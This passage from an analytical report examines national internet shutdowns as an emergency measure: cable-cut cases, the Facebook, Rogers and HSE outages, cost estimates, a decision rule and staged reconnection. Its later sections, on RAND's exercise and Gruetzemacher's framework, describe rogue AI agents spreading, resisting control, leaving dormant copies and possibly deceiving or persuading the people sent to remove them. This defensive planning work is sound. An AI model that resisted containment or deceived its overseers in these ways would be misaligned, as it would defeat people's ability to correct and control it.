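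The Yi Peng 3 caused the two cable breaks whose effects on traffic Aben measured. *Sweden says no proof Chinese ship meant to damage cables* (Jones, 2025) reports that Swedish investigators found no evidence that the crew did it deliberately, but did not clear them either. Releasing an anchor from a moving ship could injure the people operating it, which counts against a deliberate act. But according to The Record, the investigators also noted that the anchor equipment lacked the damage expected if the anchor had come loose by itself, and that the ship had dragged the anchor for a day and a half without anyone noticing.

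In October 2025, the Helsinki District Court dismissed the Eagle S case, mostly for lack of jurisdiction. It found that the anchor had fallen because its securing mechanism failed. The Moscow Times' *Finland Dismisses Case Over Baltic Cable Cuts* (2025) reports that the court classified the event as an incident of navigation. Under international law, only the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries could prosecute such an incident. Prosecutors had asked how a crew could fail to notice an anchor dragging for 90 kilometres. The officers said they had blamed the engine and the weather for the loss of speed.

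The appeals court disagreed about jurisdiction. It reasoned in part that the event stopped being a maritime accident once the Finnish Coast Guard had told the crew to raise the anchor, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*. The crew had replied that the anchors were secure, and faults were then reported on four more cables. The case has gone back to the district court, but the three officers have left Finland, according to Martin (2026), *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*.

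The evidence against the Fitburg's crew was stronger. The anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg, and the locking mechanism worked. The ship then dragged the anchor for about 130 kilometres across nine cables and a gas pipeline, damaging two of the cables. The boatswain helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact, according to PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage*. The court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months.

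According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026), the court found that both men must have known the anchor was dragging, but the indictment did not allege that the captain had explicitly ordered anyone to lower it. Their knowledge of the anchor also does not show that they were acting for the Russian government.

The Fitburg verdict took ten months, and nearly two years after the Eagle S damaged five cables, no court has ruled on whether its officers are guilty. An analyst can use one of these breaks as a test without waiting for a verdict, because even sabotage is a fair test if the saboteur chose the moment for reasons unrelated to the process. Whatever the Fitburg's crew intended, they almost certainly didn't time their voyage around a program running in Helsinki.

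## The cost of a cut, how long to hold it, and when to reconnect

Responders use the same networks as everyone else, so a cut can disable the telephones, repair tools and door locks they need for their work. A cut also costs money every day it lasts and may harm people who depend on hospitals or electronic payments. Before ordering a cut, an official has to judge whether the threat justifies that damage and how long the country can bear it.

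### When responders lose their own network

During Facebook's accidental six-hour disconnection in October 2021, the fault also disabled the means of repairing it. Facebook (2021) explained that its engineers had lost even their out-of-band access, a separate route for managing equipment, and that many of their tools for investigating faults stopped working without DNS. Engineers who went to the data centres needed extra time to get in, and the company had deliberately made the equipment there hard to modify. Some employees' badges no longer opened doors, and some had trouble making calls on their work phones, according to Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage*.

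Reconnecting was risky too. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems or crashed the services again. Engineers restored services gradually, using experience from drills in which Facebook takes a data centre or a whole region offline. They had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone, and Facebook said it would look for ways to simulate that. Facebook considered better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare failure, so it did not promise to make its buildings easier to enter.

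Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, had a longer outage on 8 July 2022. During an upgrade, staff deleted a filter that limited the routes reaching the network's core. The core routers crashed, and more than 12 million customers lost service, some for about 26 hours. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator, attributes much of the delay to Rogers' dependence on its own network. Engineers managed the routers over the core that had failed, so they had to travel to the sites. Most staff also relied on Rogers for their phones and internet, and nearly five hours passed before the company sent competitors' SIM cards to remote sites. Engineers could not see the failed routers' error logs at first and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

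Many emergency calls failed even though other companies' networks were working. Rogers' radio masts were still on, so many phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to a competitor to call 911. Responders who disable the core of a mobile network may also have to turn off its masts so that phones look for another network.

Rogers has since built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other providers for its operations centre and other critical sites. Everyone on its incident team now has a backup phone or other connection from a different company. Rogers also limited the routes that its core routers accept and began to separate the cores of its mobile and fixed networks. CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), a letter from the regulator, notes that Rogers confirmed it had implemented all the recommended measures.

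Someone planning a deliberate cut can prepare in ways that Facebook and Rogers could not, such as by stationing technicians on site beforehand with door keys, printed instructions and phones that use a different network. A short rehearsal on one building would probably reveal some unlisted dependencies.

### What a shutdown costs everyone else

Many published estimates of the cost of national shutdowns come from one calculator, the NetBlocks COST tool. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* estimates that 212 government shutdowns cost $19.7 billion worldwide. Top10VPN confirms the scope and duration of each shutdown, then uses the tool to estimate the economic loss. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) reports that, by this method, Uganda's shutdown of January 2026 cost $3.8 million a day and Iran's cost $37.4 million a day.

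The total depends heavily on when a shutdown counts as over. Simon Migliano, who calculated these figures, told Fox News that Iran's full blackout had cost more than $780 million, which is about 21 days at the daily rate of $37.4 million. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* lists the same shutdown as lasting almost 138 days, although it marks the entry as unconfirmed. At the same rate, that would cost about $5.2 billion.

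A constant daily rate is also unrealistic. Losses may grow as shops and factories run out of stock, then shrink as people find other ways to work, and customers may delay some purchases instead of cancelling them. Top10VPN assumes that the effect of a very long restriction fades, and it stopped counting Myanmar's block of X after a year. *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* gives a similar figure for Iran, but the figure comes from NetBlocks, so it is not independent confirmation. Top10VPN also has a commercial interest, because it reviews VPNs, which people buy to get around shutdowns.

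Iran's $37.4 million is roughly 3 or 4 percent of what the country produces in a day. The same share of daily American output would be about $3 billion. A cut that also stopped domestic payments and cloud services, which Iran tries to keep running, could cost several times as much.

The evidence on particular services is patchier. One source claimed that online payments in Iran halved during the first two weeks of the 2022 protests, but the protests themselves may have reduced spending. The Rogers outage interrupted Interac, a Canadian payment network. Xona Partners also list hospitals and energy companies among the affected customers, but do not measure the harm to them. The drop in Facebook's power use suggests a danger to electricity grids, because a cut that idles many large data centres would suddenly remove a lot of demand.

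Ireland provides better evidence on hospitals, because its health service, the HSE, disconnected itself deliberately. Criminals had been inside its network for eight weeks when they encrypted its files on 14 May 2021 and demanded a ransom. The HSE switched off all its computer systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), this removed the attackers' access, but health workers immediately lost every system the HSE provided, including patient records, and fell back on fax machines, analogue phones and face-to-face meetings.

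The Stack, a technology news site, reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy. The head of the HSE said there was no indication that any patient had died as a result, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. The parts of the health service still using paper records arguably coped best.

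The encryption would have disabled many of these systems anyway, so the disconnection caused only part of the disruption. The attackers released a decryption key after six days, but only about 47 percent of the servers were usable again after a month. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) put the time to restore service at 130 days, compared with an average of 70.

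### How long to hold the cut

A cut has to last long enough for people to deal with the machines behind it. Suppose a region has 10,000 machines to clean and 50 teams that can each clean 20 a day. Together they clean 1,000 a day, so the work takes ten days. If essential services can last only five days during the cut, half the machines will still need cleaning when it ends. Finishing in five days would take 100 teams, or 125 if they spend the first day travelling and setting up.

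The HSE has more than 70,000 devices. At 1,000 a day, cleaning them all would take ten weeks.

These figures assume that clean machines stay clean. If the region's internal network is still on and the number of infected machines doubles every six hours, each infected machine infects others at a rate of about 2.8 a day. Teams clearing 1,000 machines a day can keep up with only about 360 infected machines. Above that, the process spreads faster than they can remove it, at least until it runs out of machines to infect. Responders therefore have to freeze the internal network too, or patch machines faster than the process can reach them.

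In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had broken into several American government agencies through SolarWinds, a supplier of network management software. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, estimated in its *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) that removing the intruders would require three to five days off the internet. To keep the cut short, CISA had agencies do much of the work beforehand. They had to find out how far the intruders had got, strengthen their own defences, and discuss their plans only on systems that the intruders couldn't read. This approach suits a quiet spy better than a worm that doubles every six hours, because the worm would keep spreading during the preparation.

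Responders can also make essential services last longer. If pharmacies would run out of medicine first, deliveries arranged by phone might add several days and cost less than 50 extra teams. A supervised connection for ordering medicine would also help, but it could leave the system a path through the cut.

### When a cut is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that the threat is real, $q$ the chance that the cut works if it is, and $H$ the harm that a successful cut would avert. If the cut lasts $d$ days and costs $c$ a day, it pays on average when

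$$p\,q\,H > d\,c$$

Suppose a five-day cut costs $10 billion a day, the threat has a 20 percent chance of being real, and the cut has a 30 percent chance of working. The total cost is $50 billion and the chance of averting the harm is 6 percent, so the cut is worth making only if the harm would exceed $50 billion ÷ 0.06, or about $830 billion. If better evidence raised the chance that the threat is real to 50 percent, the threshold would fall to about $330 billion.

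This rule compares the cut with doing nothing, which is rarely the only alternative. Suppose responders could instead switch off a few data centres for $1 billion, with a 20 percent chance of success. If they can do only one, the national cut costs $49 billion more and adds only 2 percentage points to the chance of averting the harm, so it is the better choice only if the harm exceeds $2,450 billion.

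The rule also assumes that responders must either cut now or never cut. They could instead investigate first. For example, a day of investigation might show whether the threat is real, but the delay could lower the cut's chance of working from 30 to 20 percent. They could also cut immediately, investigate during the first day, and reconnect if the alarm was false.

| Plan | Average cost | Chance of averting the harm | Pays if the harm exceeds |
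|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at once and hold for five days | $50 billion | 6% | $830 billion |
| Investigate for a day, then cut only if the threat is real | $10 billion | 4% | $250 billion |
| Cut at once, investigate for a day, and hold only if the threat is real | $18 billion | 6% | $300 billion |

With these numbers, waiting is best when the harm is between $250 billion and $400 billion, and cutting first is best above that. Holding the cut for five days without investigating is never best. But the third plan assumes that investigators can work as well during the cut as before it, which Rogers' engineers could not do.

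False alarms do harm that the table leaves out. When the threat has a 20 percent chance of being real, four out of five cuts are false alarms. After one, network operators may be slower to obey the next order. Someone who wanted to damage a country could also fake a threat to get its government to cut the network.

Irreversible harm is harder to fit into the rule. A country can recover from losing $50 billion, but not from a catastrophe that kills most of its people, so officials might reasonably order a cut that fails the rule. But this reasoning is hard to limit. If the catastrophe is valued at $100 trillion, a 0.05 percent chance of averting it justifies a $50 billion cut, and nobody can estimate such small chances reliably. A cut can also cause irreversible harm, for example if patients die because hospitals lose access to their records.

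### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

The rule accounts only for officials' uncertainty about whether the threat is real. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, published in October 2025, the attack was clearly real, but participants didn't know who was behind it.

Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former US government officials, and the others were analysts. All 50 played senior officials advising the president. In the first turn, a cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

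Participants wanted different responses depending on the culprit. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted forceful moves to deter China around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess about the culprit in the first week could make an international cut impossible a week later.

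Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down particular systems rather than everything, but they didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could shut systems down selectively. They also asked for estimates of the wider social and economic effects of emergency measures. The exercises recorded what participants wanted but did not test whether it would work.

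### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher also makes the response depend on whether the cause is an accident, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, or an AI deliberately resisting control.

For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which disconnect systems automatically when they pass a preset limit. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast. People then investigate and usually reconnect the systems soon. If the breaker fails, the systems should stay disconnected. Against an adversary, he recommends graded escalation, in which officials authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts both kinds of response into three classes of severity.

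| Class | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one facility | Closer monitoring and isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, and denying access to computing power | Emergency shutdowns of AI systems and division of national networks |
| 2: emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

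Circuit breakers save time, which matters against anything that spreads in minutes, but they can trip by mistake. If a breaker checks the network once a minute and wrongly trips once in a million checks, it will cause a false alarm about once every two years. That rate might be tolerable for one data centre. Gruetzemacher considers breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm could be catastrophic.

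He suggests that a class of measures becomes justified when the incident would do about as much damage as the measures. This threshold is too low unless responders are nearly certain that the threat is real and that the measures will work. With the 6 percent chance in the earlier example, the incident would have to do about 17 times as much damage as the measures.

The framework doesn't explain how to tell an accident from an adversary, which is its main gap and one Gruetzemacher acknowledges. If responders mistook a hostile AI for an accident, they might reset the breaker and let it out. He partly addresses this by having systems restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and stay there until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

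He recommends removing the threat before relaxing containment. After an accident, this may only require disabling the mechanism the systems used to coordinate. Against an adversary it is much harder, partly because a contained AI that is still running could try to deceive or persuade the people sent to remove it. If responders also waited for proof that no dormant copy remained, they might never reconnect. Reconnecting in stages limits the damage if they have missed a copy.

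### Reconnecting in stages

CISA says that before reconnecting, agencies should check that they have finished every task on every affected system, and should keep off the network any machine they haven't fully cleaned. Senior leaders then receive an assessment of the remaining risk and decide whether to reconnect. An outside body can also make this decision. Under CISA's *ED 21-01*, an emergency directive about the same intrusion, agencies could not return the affected servers to their networks until CISA told them to.

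A sensible order for a whole region would be:

1. Start the monitoring equipment and the responders' own communications while the outside links are still down.
2. Connect the cleaned machines to each other in small, separate groups, and watch for activity.
3. Open a filtered connection to the outside for hospitals, payments and other essential services, which may contact only listed addresses.
4. Restore other traffic in batches, slowly enough to avoid a surge.
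5. Keep machines that nobody has cleaned offline.

Officials should list the essential services in advance. The HSE had no such list, so its teams could not at first concentrate on the most important systems. Rogers restored its mobile network first because this gave the most customers access to 911, and it limited how fast phones could reconnect so they wouldn't overload the network.

Each stage has to last long enough for the monitors to detect a surviving copy. If the number of copies doubles every six hours and the monitors can detect the process once it has 16 copies, a single survivor will take 24 hours to become detectable, so moving to the next stage after 12 hours would be too soon.

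The first batch also has to be large enough to be a useful test. Suppose ten of the 10,000 machines still carry a live copy. A random batch of 500 has a 40 percent chance of including at least one of the ten, and a batch of 2,000 has an 89 percent chance. A larger batch exposes more machines if something goes wrong, so responders might start with 500 and move to 2,000 only if they find nothing.

Before restoring the first link, responders should agree on what would make them cut again, because afterwards they will be under pressure to keep services running. For example, they might disconnect a batch if one of its machines contacts an address that the process used, and cut off the whole region again if this happens in two separate batches. They should also disconnect any batch whose monitoring fails, because they could no longer see what it was doing. The legal order for the first cut should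 allow a second, and technicians should stay at the sites so they can act within minutes.

CISA planned further security work for the 60 days after reconnection. It also advised agencies to keep watching for the SolarWinds intruders for weeks, because they had shown "extreme patience", as Alder reported in The HIPAA Journal.
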